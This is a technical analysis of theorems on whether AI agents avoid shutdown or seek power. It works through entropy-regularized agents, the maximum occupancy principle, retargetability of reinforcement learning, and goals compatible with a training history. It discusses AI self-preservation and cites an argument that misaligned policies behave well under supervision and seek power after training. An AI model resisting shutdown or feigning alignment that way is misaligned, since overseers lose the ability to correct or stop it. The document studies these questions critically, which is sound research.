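| γ | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.424 | 0.548 |
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.850 |
| 0.99 | below 0.0001 | above 0.9999 |

At T = 1 and γ = 0.9, the agent switches off 94% of the time, even though it would have an endless series of choices if it stayed on. A plan-level agent with the same T and γ stays on more than half the time with only 13 two-way choices. Discounting the number of options therefore has a large effect at moderate γ.

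For the Boltzmann-rational agents, raising γ at a fixed temperature had the same effect as lowering the temperature. When randomness is rewarded, future bonuses and future rewards both grow by a factor of 1/(1−γ). A more farsighted agent therefore chooses more consistently, and at T = 2 it chooses against the branch with the higher reward.

Multiplying the objective by 1−γ and letting γ approach 1 gives the general form of this trade-off. In the farsighted limit, an entropy-regularized agent maximizes

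average reward per step + T · (average entropy of its actions per step).

The second average is the agent's entropy rate. Shutdown has an entropy rate of 0, so the agent prefers it only if its reward per step is higher than the best mix of reward and randomness available elsewhere. In the original shutdown example, all three final states have an entropy rate of 0, and the randomness of the single choice at h adds nothing to a long-run average. The agent therefore chooses by reward alone, as a farsighted optimal agent does, unless the best final rewards on the two branches tie.

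### The number of actions is up to the modeller

All these odds assume that a machine that is off has only one action. If it instead has k actions that do nothing, V(d) gains the same T ln k per step. In the case with endless choices, at k = 2 and γ = 0.9, this reduces the odds of "on" from 512 to 1 to even. In the original example, two idle actions in each of d, a and b have the same effect. If only d gets two idle actions, the high-temperature odds at γ = 0.9 are about 274 to 1 in favour of "off". None of these changes lets the machine do anything new or alters where it can go.

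An optimal agent would ignore duplicate actions, because they don't change the set of possible visit distributions. Plan-level Boltzmann agents are sensitive to duplicate plans, but an entropy-regularized agent counts a duplicate again at every step. With nine movement actions instead of five, a robot on a grid can move diagonally but reach no new squares. Its odds of avoiding shutdown at γ = 0.9 still rise from about 2 million to about 390 million.

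A single action seems the right way to model physical shutdown, since a machine without power has nothing to choose. Many training environments have the same effect because they end the episode at a terminal state and give no further reward or bonus for randomness. But if an environment gives every state, including terminal states, the same list of actions, the preference for keeping options open disappears. At high temperature, every state then has the same value and the policy becomes uniformly random.

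When actions are real numbers, such as the forces on a joint, even the sign of the bonus can depend on the units. Pitis notes that entropy for such actions requires a reference measure, and that soft actor-critic uses ordinary length or volume in the designer's chosen coordinates. An agent that picks a number between 0 and 1/2 can then earn at most ln(1/2) in entropy per step, which is negative. If shutdown is worth 0 and rewards are equal, the formula above with k = 1/2 gives odds of 512 to 1 in favor of shutdown at γ = 0.9. If the same action is measured in units a quarter as large, it runs from 0 to 2, and the odds become 512 to 1 against shutdown.

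### Wanting options and needing them

An optimal agent in the shutdown example gains nothing from being able to reach state b if state a is better. Its preference for options is instrumental because it depends on what the options offer. The entropy-regularized agent also has a built-in preference for options, and will give up as much as T ln 2 in reward to have two actions instead of one, even if both lead to equally good states.

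The two preferences can be told apart by counting goals. Let a and b each have two actions that leave the machine where it is, let d have one, and draw the three final rewards independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In the farsighted limit, "off" wins only if r(d) exceeds the better of r(a) and r(b) by more than T ln 2. The chance of this is (1 − T ln 2)³/3 as long as T is below 1/ln 2, and 0 above that:

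| T | Share of goals for which the agent switches off |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 9% |
| 1.44 or more | 0% |

At T = 0 the agent stays on for two-thirds of goals, and it does so for instrumental reasons. Any increase above two-thirds comes from the bonus, and giving d a second idle action removes it. Pitis proves that the return an entropy-regularized policy earns, excluding the bonus, never rises as T rises. Keeping options open for the bonus therefore serves the agent's goal no better and often worse, whereas keeping them open for instrumental reasons serves it better.

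The same preference conflicts with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theory, which rests partly on the Independence axiom. The axiom implies that a lottery is worth the weighted average of its prizes. Suppose a and b are equally good. If the environment tosses a fair coin at h to decide between them, the toss is worth as much as either one. If an entropy-regularized agent tosses the coin itself, it values the toss at T ln 2 more, even though the probabilities and results are the same.

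Pitis resolves the conflict by distinguishing chance from choice. Independence continues to govern lotteries that the environment runs, and other axioms govern the agent's own choices:

- The relative odds of two actions depend only on the difference between their values.
- The probability of an action depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it.
- A better action is always more likely, and improving an action never makes the menu worse.

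Together with the usual axioms for chance, these axioms imply both the exponential rule and a bonus of exactly T times the entropy. An action that the agent takes with probability p then adds −T ln(1−p) to the value of the menu, which is T ln 2 for each of two equally good actions. Pitis describes the second axiom as a strong assumption on which much of the result depends. The theorem also needs at least three actions, because many other rules satisfy the axioms when there are only two.

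The axioms thus determine how much a choice is worth to an agent that values choosing, but not why it should value choosing. Pitis acknowledges this and treats whether it does as a design decision. His reason for valuing choice is that an agent can adapt its own choice as its estimates change, but is stuck with a lottery that someone else runs. This is a good reason for an agent that is still learning, but it doesn't apply in the shutdown example, where the agent gets the same bonus even though it already knows everything it could learn. The axioms also don't show that a machine has more choices when it is on. Pitis gives every state the same set of actions, so a machine that is off would still collect its full bonus.

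### Agents that survive without any reward

Some researchers have removed reward and kept only the bonus for randomness. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) propose the maximum occupancy principle, which holds that animals and artificial agents act to maximize the discounted entropy of their future paths. In most of their experiments only the entropy of actions counts, so the agent follows an entropy-regularized policy with every reward set to zero. Death is a state with one action, so its value is zero. They write that their framework "implicitly incorporates a survival instinct".

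Their first test uses a grid of four five-by-five rooms, with food in one corner of each. The agent loses a unit of energy at every step, can store up to 100 units, and dies at zero. It can move in eight directions or do nothing, but once dead it can only do nothing. An earlier version, *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), gives the discount factor as 0.99. For comparison, the researchers built an agent that earns 1 for every step it stays alive, plus a tiny reward for food. They made it act at random 45% of the time, the level of randomness at which it still survived as long as the path-entropy agent.

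In episodes of 50,000 steps, the path-entropy agent roamed through all four rooms, while the rewarded agent stayed close to one food source most of the time. An agent that moved completely at random starved before seeing much of the grid. The path-entropy agent stopped wandering when its energy ran low and went to the food with almost no randomness.

The odds worked out above explain this switch. With nine actions and γ = 0.99, the odds of choosing a step that leads to a long life over a fatal one can be as high as 9⁹⁹ to 1, so the agent almost never takes a fatal step if it has an alternative. Walls and hunger lower this figure, but it would have to fall enormously before fatal steps became common. At γ = 0.5 the odds would be at most 9 to 1, and at γ = 0 the agent would be the random walker. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) likewise attributes the apparent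 goal-directedness of such agents to their concern for longer-term entropy, which balances the pull towards acting as randomly as possible at every step.

The same pattern appeared in other tasks. A simulated mouse with a cat between it and its food lured the cat around an obstacle, going in each direction about equally often. An agent rewarded for staying alive went clockwise in up to 90% of cases. A cart with a pole hinged to it kept the pole swinging without letting it fall too far. A four-legged robot, trained using soft actor-critic with zero reward, learned to stand and walk because an episode ended when its torso touched the ground.

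Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also varied γ in a version of the four rooms where moves in one room had random results. They added a bonus for unpredictable outcomes, which can draw the agent into that room. The agent spent less time there as γ increased, because it could not reliably reach food without control over its moves. A longer horizon can therefore make an agent more cautious even when the reward for randomness stays the same.

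These agents survive without being told to, but the bonus for randomness is much like a reward for staying alive, of up to ln 9 per step in the four rooms. Their survival is therefore about as surprising as the rewarded agent's. Their behaviour also remains varied while they survive, which is the more distinctive finding.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also describe a version that gives no bonus for having more actions available. It rewards closeness to a default policy that chooses uniformly among the available actions, which is equivalent to subtracting the logarithm of the number of actions from the entropy bonus at every step. Without any other reward, the best policy is then to move at random, even if some moves are fatal. They consider this self-defeating for a theory of behaviour. This version matters for shutdown because the usual training of language models on human feedback also penalizes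 straying from a reference policy, and such a penalty doesn't by itself give a model a reason to prefer states with more actions.

A follow-up, *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026), compares path entropy with two other theories of behaviour without external reward. It places agents on a five-by-five grid with two food sources, which may be empty, and the agents can check a source only by going there. The path-entropy agents moved between the two sources, depending on their energy and on where they believed there was food. Active-inference agents, which seek information and states that match a preset preference, mostly stayed near one source, as did agents that maximize their control over what they will observe. The researchers gave the active-inference agents an aversion to death by marking zero energy as a state to avoid. The path-entropy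 agents' aversion follows from the rule that an agent with zero energy can only stay where it is.

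## Does reinforcement learning meet the retargetability condition?

The agents discussed so far choose from a menu of plans by some rule. In reinforcement learning, the designer instead gives a reward function to a training process, which produces a policy that then acts. The finished policy may not use the reward at all, so Turner and Tadepalli treat the whole training process as the decision procedure. Its parameter is the reward function R, and p(X | R) is the probability that training with R produces a policy that brings about an outcome in X. This probability accounts for randomness in training, such as a neural network's starting weights and the actions tried along the way. Retargetability is then a property of the training process, even though the policies it produces are what may seek power.

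### The training criterion

Nobody can calculate p(X | R) for a large neural network, but Turner gives a criterion that only compares training runs with each other. Let B contain n copies of A, through the relabellings φ₁ to φₙ, and consider a set of reward functions that is closed under permutation. The criterion is that for every R in the set and every i,

p(A | R) ≤ p(φᵢ·A | φᵢ·R).

If some reward function produces machines that switch off in 90% of training runs, then swapping the rewards of d and a must produce machines that end up in a in at least 90% of runs.

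If every policy ends up in either A or B, and the copies don't overlap, the n-fold majority follows. When training with R leads to A more often than to B, it leads to A in more than half of all runs. By the criterion, training with φᵢ·R then leads to the i-th copy, and therefore to B, in more than half of all runs. No reward function can lead to two separate copies more than half the time each, so the reward functions obtained through different relabellings are always distinct, and the counting argument behind the n-fold theorem applies. If policies can also do something outside both sets, the criterion guarantees only a simple majority. For several copies, Turner and Tadepalli's general lemma also requires, roughly, that exchanging A with one copy does not make another copy less likely.

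The criterion requires the outcomes in B to be at least as easy to learn as their counterparts in A, but training doesn't have to produce optimal policies. The learning requirement is demanding in the case of shutdown, because learning to press an off switch is usually much easier than learning to do something complicated while staying on.

### A learner with five arms

The paper fully analyses only one learning algorithm, which solves a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly pulls one of several "arms" with unknown rewards. The five arms here are the possible first moves in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and each has a fixed reward. The learner keeps an estimate of each arm's reward and replaces it with the latest reward from that arm. In each of 100 trials, it pulls the arm with the highest estimate, except that with probability ε it pulls one of the other four. After training, it always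 pulls the arm with the highest estimate.

Turner and Tadepalli claim a four-fold majority for arms 2 to 5 over arm 1. One pull is enough to learn an arm's reward. At worst, the learner tries the best arm only when it explores, with a chance of ε/4 per trial, so it ends up choosing that arm with probability at least

1 − (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰.

At ε = 0.1 this probability is 0.92, so the agent usually chooses the arm with the best reward. Arm 1 has the best reward in a fifth of all arrangements, so arrangements that favor another arm outnumber those that favor arm 1 by four to one.

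But the proof treats this probability as close to 1 without fixing ε, and at ε = 0.01 the bound is only 0.22. The proof also allows any starting estimates, yet relies on a symmetry between the arms that exists only if the estimates start out equal. To see the effect, let the five rewards be different and all higher than the starting estimates, and give arm 1 a slightly higher starting estimate than the others. The table shows the chance that training ends with arm 1:

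| Rank of arm 1's reward | Head start, ε = 0.1 | Head start, ε = 0.01 | Equal start, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| Second | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Fourth | below 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Worst | below 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Arrangements that favour arm 1 | 24 of 120 | 72 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

In the middle column, the learner tends to stay with arm 1 even when two other arms give higher rewards, and arm 1 has a majority of three to two. So the claim is false for some starting estimates when exploration is rare. With 100 trials and no tied rewards, it holds for any starting estimates once ε exceeds about 0.028, because the learner then finds the best arm more than half the time.

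A head start is a simple case of inductive bias, a learner's tendency towards some behaviours before reward has any influence. Neural networks also have inductive biases, but these are much harder to identify than a starting estimate.

Even where the four-fold majority holds, it applies only to first moves, so it shows that learning can be retargetable but not that the learner survives.

### Leaving the first room

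For longer-term behaviour, Turner and Tadepalli reward only what appears on the screen at step 1,000. They start with an exact maximizer, which finds the best possible final screen and a policy that reaches it. Far more final screens require the player to leave the first room than can be reached by staying, because leaving gives access to more rooms, items and scores. If there are at least n times as many, each first-room screen can be swapped with n different outside screens, so leaving has an n-fold majority. The paper proves this step but argues only informally that n is large, without counting the screens.

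A player can also leave, come back and end on a screen that it could have seen without leaving. The proof counts such screens as outcomes of staying, so it can only understate the tendency to leave.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) criticizes the power-seeking theorems for assuming an agent that maximizes, or was trained to maximize, a discounted sum of rewards. This analysis is an exception because it doesn't use discounting. A learning algorithm that discounts could still have trouble with such a late reward, because at γ = 0.99 a reward at step 1,000 has only about 0.004% of the weight of the same reward at the start.

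A reward function that gives every screen an unrelated number would look like noise to a person. The paper therefore also considers rewards that add up the values of the keys, swords, torches and amulets the player holds at the end. A player that stays in the first room can finish with one key or nothing, while a player that leaves can finish with only a sword, a torch or an amulet. Swapping the key's value with that of each other item gives three copies of the reward function, and so a three-fold majority for leaving.

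The paper states this result for all item values but proves it only for positive ones. With positive values, the permutations are hardly needed. In the paper's description of the nearby rooms, a player can finish with both a key and a sword. Item values add up, so the two together are always worth more than the key alone, and an exact maximizer that can get both will leave the room whatever the positive values are.

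### Rewards the learner never finds

An exact maximizer can search through every path of 1,000 steps, whereas a learning algorithm has to find the items during training. DQN, a 2015 algorithm that learned many Atari games using a neural network to estimate the value of each action, scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge* in published tests. Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never reached the first key. If so, changing the value of keys or swords would not have affected its training, because it would still have received zero reward at every step. DQN would therefore stay in the first room for every reward function of this type, and so fail the retargetability condition.

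They did not test this inference by training DQN on different item values, but it seems sound. It applies only to rewards for items. A reward for moving towards the door, for example, would have given DQN something to learn from.

DQN's failure also shows that inductive bias matters more than it first appears. A learner that never finds any reward is in the same position as one with an all-zero reward function, which stays the same under every permutation. Its behavior then depends on its biases, even though the designer wrote an ordinary reward function.

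The paper contrasts DQN with an imagined algorithm that can explore the first room and three rooms to its right. The player can finish with nothing, a key, a sword, or both. Suppose the items have different positive values and the trained player stays in the first room. The key must then be worth more than the sword, since otherwise the player would have fetched the sword. Swapping the values makes the player leave, so the algorithm meets the simple retargetability condition. Here too, the swap matters only if the player can finish with just one item. A player that knew how to get both would never have stayed, and the condition would hold because there was nothing to retarget.

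The effect of exploration is easier to measure in the shutdown example. Put ten steps between "on" and the choice of a or b, and let one of the two actions at each of these steps switch the machine off. During training the machine acts at random in every episode and remembers the reward of each final state it reaches. Afterwards it goes to the best final state it has found. A random episode reaches a with probability 1/4,096, and likewise b. With rewards of 10, 5 and 0 for the three final states in all six arrangements, the votes are:

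| Training episodes | Chance of having found a | Favour "on" | Favour "off" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0 | 6 |
| 2,000 | 0.39 | 2 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 4 | 2 |

A farsighted optimal agent would favour "on" in four of the six cases, no matter how narrow the path is. After 100 episodes, the trained machine has usually seen only d, so it switches off whatever the rewards are. After 2,000 episodes, it usually stays on only if both a and b are better than d, because then finding either one is enough.

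Turner's criterion is sufficient for the majority but not necessary. At 10,000 episodes the machine is retargetable from "off" to "on" and has the full two-to-one majority, yet it fails the criterion. When d has the best reward, the machine is practically certain to learn to switch off, but when a has the best reward, it learns to reach a only 91% of the time.

### Are better algorithms more retargetable?

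Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms tend to be more retargetable, since an algorithm is more useful if people can direct it to many tasks. Go-Explore, which solved *Montezuma's Revenge* in 2021, records how to return to places it has already found. Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be much more retargetable than DQN, but they did not test this.

They also imagine a reward of 1 for the game's starting state and 0 for everything else. Any reasonable algorithm learns to stay put. If the designer moves that reward to the end of the game, only an algorithm capable of finishing the game can learn to reach it. They apply the same reasoning to shutdown. In their view, the reinforcement learning agents of 2022 posed no danger of staying on against their designers' wishes because they could not learn the complex actions this requires, and more capable training would remove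 that limitation.

The corridor example fits this speculation, since with more training the arrangements went from all favouring "off" to mostly favouring "on". The bandit with equal starting estimates shows the opposite trend. At ε = 0.01 all 120 arrangements favour arms 2 to 5, and raising ε to 0.1 makes the learner better but reduces the majority to four to one. Better learning moves the split towards that of an optimal agent, whichever side it starts from. If most arrangements in an environment lead optimal agents to shut down, better algorithms should shut down more reliably there.

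Turner and Tadepalli also conjecture, more formally, that if a decision procedure changes step by step and converges to one with an n-fold majority, then under "rather mild conditions" it has the same majority from some finite step onwards. An example of such convergence is value iteration, a standard method for calculating optimal policies, which converges to optimal choice.

This is true within a single orbit without ties, but the number of steps needed can differ between orbits. For example, the Pac-Man agent that maximizes utility after adding a bonus of 4 for death could instead use a bonus of 4/t at step t. For any utilities without ties, its choices would converge to those of an ordinary maximizer. Yet at every step t, it would still choose death under all six arrangements of the utilities 1/t, 0.5/t and 0. No finite number of steps is enough for all orbits, so the conjecture needs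 a condition that rules out such cases. Requiring equally fast convergence for all reward functions would be enough, but that isn't a mild condition, because arbitrarily small differences in reward can decide what is optimal.

Convergence is also a strong assumption for real training. The usual guarantees require the learner to keep trying every action in every state, and Turner points out that a real-world machine that did this would soon destroy itself.

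### The rewards that designers write

Turner's criterion applies to a set of reward functions that is closed under permutation, but designers rarely work with such a set. For example, if training episodes end when the machine switches off, then r(d), the reward for switching off, is 0 in every reward function the designers could write. Swapping the rewards of d and a then usually gives a function outside the set, so the theorem doesn't apply.

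Whether a farsighted machine stays on depends on the signs of the other rewards. It stays on if a or b gives a positive reward per step, and switches off if both give negative rewards. If the designers write only positive rewards, the machine always stays on, which is a worse skew than two to one. If they penalize every step, it always switches off.

Designers also add smaller rewards along the way to help a learner find a distant goal. Suppose these rewards lead towards a, and the designers then swap only the final rewards of a and b. The smaller rewards still lead to a, so the learner may find b less often than it found a before. For the criterion to hold, the smaller rewards would have to help at least as much after the swap. Item values are a more favourable case, since a designer could just as easily have valued swords above keys. But there are far fewer permutations of item values than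 of all possible screens, and the large majorities in the paper come from permuting screens.

### Reward as a training signal

Turner raised a different objection to his own theorems in 2022, which he summarized as "reward is not the optimization target". In many reinforcement learning methods, the reward determines how training changes the network. Suppose a robot gets a reward when it puts rubbish in a bin. The update strengthens whatever computations led to that action, such as recognizing rubbish and picking it up. The robot may come to pursue clean rooms, or just form a habit of picking things up, without ever aiming at the reward. Turner and Tadepalli accept this point in a footnote and add that reward doesn't ensure that the network will optimize reward outside its training situations.

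Others disagree about how widely the argument applies. The online question *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Some algorithms explicitly plan for reward, and a simpler algorithm could train a network that learns to plan this way internally. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models have already learned what reward is when reinforcement learning begins. He still doesn't expect ordinary training alone to produce reward-seeking.

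*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human override as a disadvantage to an AI system, treats Turner's objection as a general caution against inferring what trained policies do from what optimal policies do. That caution is right for the 2021 theorems, but it applies less to the training criterion, which concerns only how behaviour changes with the reward. If a different reward would have produced a robot that waters plants, the training process is retargetable between the two tasks, whatever either robot values.

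The objection does make it less certain that a trained machine will pursue whichever outcome is rewarded. If a always lies behind a green door during training, a network might learn to go through green doors. Swapping the rewards of a and d might then produce a machine that avoids green doors but doesn't necessarily switch off. Outside training, a may lie behind some other door, and the learned behaviour may then have no connection to the rewarded outcome. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would give an advanced agent different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change that person's priorities. Their prediction that advanced reinforcement learning will produce power-seeking policies for most reward functions depends on this speculation.

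Turner notes that one can test the criterion in simulation by training the same system on many reward functions and checking whether its behaviour follows them. Such a test would have to include rewards for being switched off and check behaviour in situations that differ from training.

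## What changes when goals must fit a training history?

The 2021 theorems count goals that no training process would plausibly produce. A machine that has behaved well for millions of training steps has presumably learned a goal that fits that behaviour. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore count only the goals under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They argue that most of these goals would still lead the agent to avoid shutdown in a situation it never met in training.

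### Goals that fit

Krakovna and Kramar divide the environment's states into those the agent visited during training and those it didn't. Their training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the trained agent's action is best in each visited state. They assume the agent has learned one of these reward functions, which may not be the one its designers used.

Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin is always at the end of the level, so the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end both fit the training history. The two goals lead to different behavior only when someone moves the coin. In published experiments, the agent then ignored the coin and ran to the end.

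Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, studies almost the same set under the name "feasible reward set". *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) describes it as all the reward functions for which the demonstrator's policy maximizes return. The set is very large. If training never ends early, even a reward function that gives every state the same value fits, because every action is then equally good. Multiplying all the values of a fitting reward function by 10 also gives one that fits.

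Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from this set. Since the values can grow without limit, a uniform draw requires restricting them to some range, such as 0 to 1. A bigger problem is that a uniform draw would almost never produce the CoinRun agent, because most fitting reward functions give unrelated values to the unvisited states, and few of them would send an agent straight to the end of a new level. The theorem may still be useful, because it predicts only whether the agent avoids shutdown, not what it does instead.

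### Swapping two rewards

After training, the agent enters a new state where one action shuts it down and all others keep it running. The shutdown action leads to a terminal state that the agent did not visit in training. All rewards are zero or positive, and the agent receives the terminal state's reward only once. The proof compares the terminal state with recurrent states, which the agent can keep returning to forever.

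Let V be the discounted number of visits to a recurrent state that the agent can reach from the new state, where a visit at the next step counts as 1. Let x be the reward for shutdown and y the reward for the recurrent state.

1. Suppose shutdown is optimal and the agent is not indifferent. Then x is at least V · y, since otherwise the agent would do better by going to the recurrent state again and again.
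2. If V is greater than 1, it follows that x is greater than y.
3. Now swap the two rewards. Shutdown pays y, and the recurrent state gives a return of at least V · x. This is more than x, and so more than y.

Shutdown is therefore no longer optimal. The swap changes only the rewards of unvisited states, so Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the new goal still fits the training history. If n recurrent states have a visit count above 1, there are n such swaps, and each produces a different goal because it gives the high reward x to a different state. This meets the conditions for an n-fold majority, so at least n/(n+1) of the fitting goals, excluding indifferent ones, make the agent avoid shutdown.

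The discount factor γ decides which recurrent states count. If the agent first reaches a state after k steps and then returns to it every p steps,

V = γ^(k−1) / (1 − γ^p).

This exceeds 1 when γ is above the following values:

| Steps to the state (k) | Agent stays there (p = 1) | Agent returns every 10 steps (p = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
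| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

These requirements are modest. An agent with γ = 0.99 can use recurrent states 100 steps away. As γ approaches 1, V grows without limit for every recurrent state, so n rises to the number of recurrent states the agent can reach.

In the shutdown example, if the new state is the start, the machine can reach a or b in two steps and stay there, so V is γ/(1−γ). This is above 1 for any γ above 1/2, so the two-to-one majority for "on" holds in every orbit for all such γ. When d gave its reward at every step, the majority failed in some orbits at every γ below 1.

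*The Veto Variable* describes this work as moving the idealization "from optimality to training-compatibility". That is slightly too generous, because the proof still assumes that the agent acts optimally for its learned goal in the new state, which optimal behavior in training doesn't guarantee.

In the shutdown example, however, a weaker assumption is enough. The earlier argument about a shutdown delayed by one step also works for this swap, and it covers plan-level Boltzmann-rational agents and satisficers. The two-to-one majority therefore holds for both kinds of agent whenever γ is above 1/2, provided the swapped goals still fit the training history.

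In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) defines the problem that matters for catastrophic risk as designing competent agents that shut down on request, and don't try to prevent such requests, when their actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. He counts the theorem among the formal arguments that this is difficult, and argues that leading arguments of this kind need substantial further assumptions. In Krakovna and Kramar's new state, nobody asks the machine to shut down and there is no catastrophe to prevent. A machine that declines to switch itself off might still comply when someone asks, if its goal gives weight to the request.

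### How often shutdown pays

The proof depends heavily on the agent receiving the shutdown reward only once. At γ = 0.99, an agent that settles in state *a* receives a total of 99 times that state's reward, discounted on the same scale as the shutdown reward. The shutdown reward must therefore be at least 99 times the reward of *a* for shutdown to be worth choosing.

Suppose instead that the shutdown state gives reward at every step, as in the 2021 theorems. Its visit count becomes 1/(1−γ), and no state that takes longer to reach can match this at any γ below 1. Let r(d) = 1, r(a) = 0.95, r(h) = r(b) = 0 and γ = 0.9. If we multiply all returns by (1−γ)/γ, "off" is worth 1 and "on" 0.855. Swapping the rewards of d and a changes these values to 0.95 and 0.9, so the swap fails to make "on" better. As γ approaches 1, the ratio between the visit counts of a state where the agent can stay and the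 shutdown state approaches 1. A state that the agent can revisit only every p steps gets 1/p of the visits even in that limit.

The right version depends on what the learned goal is about. Counting the reward after shutdown only once suits training environments that end the episode at shutdown. But if a robot's goal is a clean room, the room stays clean after the robot switches off, so it seems natural to count every later step. A goal that counts the world after shutdown only once already gives the agent a strong reason to stay on, whatever else the goal rewards.

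The requirement that no reward is negative matters for the same reason. Step 3 of the proof needs V · x to be greater than x, which is false if x is negative, because many visits to a bad state are worse than one. The table shows how often "on" is optimal in the shutdown example when the rewards of d, h, a and b are independent and uniform:

| γ | d pays once, rewards from 0 to 1 | d pays once, rewards from −1 to 0 | d pays every step, either range |
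|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.963 | 0.185 | 0.600 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.036 | 0.650 |
| 0.99 | above 0.999 | 0.003 | 0.665 |

Subtracting 1 from every reward turns a machine that almost always stays on into one that almost always switches off. In the last column the subtraction changes nothing, because every plan there has the same total of discounted visits.

The figures of 0.963 and above are also far higher than the guaranteed two-thirds, mostly because the machine is rewarded repeatedly for staying on. The number of options has little effect. With a single final state behind "on", where the theorem guarantees only one half, the machine with positive rewards still stays on for 98% of goals at γ = 0.9.

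Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a similar reversal for an idealized agent that knows its environment exactly. In their model, a dead agent receives no more observations or rewards, which they show is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always 0. If rewards are never negative and the agent can still get some reward by living, it avoids certain death. If all rewards are negative, it takes the first action that leads to certain death. They call this change unusual because shifting the reward scale normally doesn't change an agent's behaviour.

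When rewards can be negative as well as positive, most reward functions can again favor staying on. If rewards are uniform between −1 and 1 and shutdown gives its reward only once, then in the farsighted limit the machine stays on unless every final state it could reach by staying on has a negative reward. The probability of staying on is therefore 3/4 with two such states and over 99.9% with ten, so the number of options does matter here.

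### When training states lead to unvisited ones

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no training state is reachable from the new state. They call this a significant distribution shift, meaning a large difference between the situations in training and those after it. CoinRun satisfies the assumption, because an agent in a level where the coin has been moved can't get back to a training level.

The swap doesn't need this assumption. If the machine could return to a state from training, staying on would only become more attractive, and we can leave such states out when counting n. But the proof does require that training states not lead to the states whose rewards are swapped, which the assumption doesn't guarantee.

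This is because a goal fits if the agent's training behaviour was optimal for it, and that depends on the alternatives the agent turned down. A swap doesn't change the rewards the agent received in training, but it can make one of those alternatives better.

Adding a training phase to the shutdown example shows this. The machine begins in a state where it can "work" or "wander". Working leads to state w, where the machine stays and receives a reward of 0.5 per step. Wandering leads to h, and from there to a or b. In training the machine always works, so it never visits h, a or b. Its operators then put it in the start state of the shutdown example, from which it cannot reach any state it visited in training. Shutdown gives its reward only once, and h has a reward of 0.

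Consider the three goals that give a reward of 1 to one of d, a and b and 0 to the other two:

| State with reward 1 | Choice in the new state | Does the goal fit the training history? |
|---|---|---|
| d | "off" | at every γ |
| a | "on" | only if γ is at most 0.5 |
| b | "on" | only if γ is at most 0.5 |

If the machine had wanted a and had been farsighted, it would have wandered off during training. But the swap argument only works for γ above 0.5. At every discount factor where the theorem promises a two-to-one majority for "on", the only one of these three goals that fits is the one that favours "off". (The two thresholds coincide because w pays 0.5. With 0.7, the goals for a and b would fit up to γ = 0.7.)

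A higher γ therefore makes more recurrent states usable for the swap, but it also gives more weight to distant states that the machine could have reached in training and didn't, so fewer goals fit. If the rewards of d, a and b are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the share of goals that fit in this example is 1/(4γ²) when γ is at least 0.5. This share falls from 69% at γ = 0.6 to 31% at γ = 0.9, and approaches 25% as γ approaches 1.

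How much this changes the machine's likely choice depends again on how often shutdown gives a reward. At γ = 0.9, if d gives its reward only once, requiring goals to fit the training history raises the share that favour "off" from 0.4% to 1.3%, so nearly all goals still favour "on". If d gives a reward at every step, the share that favour "on" drops from 60% to 33%. Making more final states reachable through "on" doesn't restore the majority, because the machine turned them all down in training for a reward of 0.5. None of them can therefore be worth much more than that, whereas training put no limit on the value of d.

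The effect reverses if the behaviour seen in training is what gets the machine released. Suppose the machine can idle for ever at 0.5 per step, or do one step of unrewarded work, after which its operators release it into the new state. It chooses to work. A goal that gives 1 per step for a explains this choice if γ is above about 0.79, because the work leads to more reward later. A goal that gives a single reward of 1 for shutdown doesn't explain it at any γ. So in this case, goals that favour staying on fit the behaviour better when the machine is farsighted.

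*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that policies with broad misaligned goals would follow human preferences only while they expect supervisors to penalize anything else, and would seek power more directly once they detect that training is over. Such policies would fit the training history because behaving well during training lets them pursue their goals afterwards.

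In all these cases the definition assumes that the agent knew where its unused options led. A real learner that never entered h may not know that a exists, in which case its failure to go there is no evidence of how much it would value a. Inverse reinforcement learning has a related problem when its data cover only part of an environment. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) addresses this problem by defining a best-case and a worst-case measure of how well a reward function fits such data. In the example, the goals for a and b could fit in the best case, because the training data are consistent with h leading nowhere.

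### A preference for simple goals

The theorem doesn't strictly need a uniform draw. It is enough that a goal and its swapped versions are equally likely. If each swapped version is only 1/c times as likely as the original, the same counting gives a weaker guarantee, and at least

n / (n + c)

of the probability, leaving out indifferent goals, falls on goals that avoid shutdown.

Suppose that training favors simple goals, so that each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its probability. If the goal "be switched off" is three bits shorter than "be in a" or "be in b", then c is 8, and with n = 2 the guarantee falls from 67% to 20%. Even with a million recurrent states, a 20-bit advantage for shutdown lowers the guarantee to about one half. Specifying one state among a million takes about 20 bits, so if each goal rewards a single state, the extra description length roughly cancels the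 effect of having so many states behind "on".

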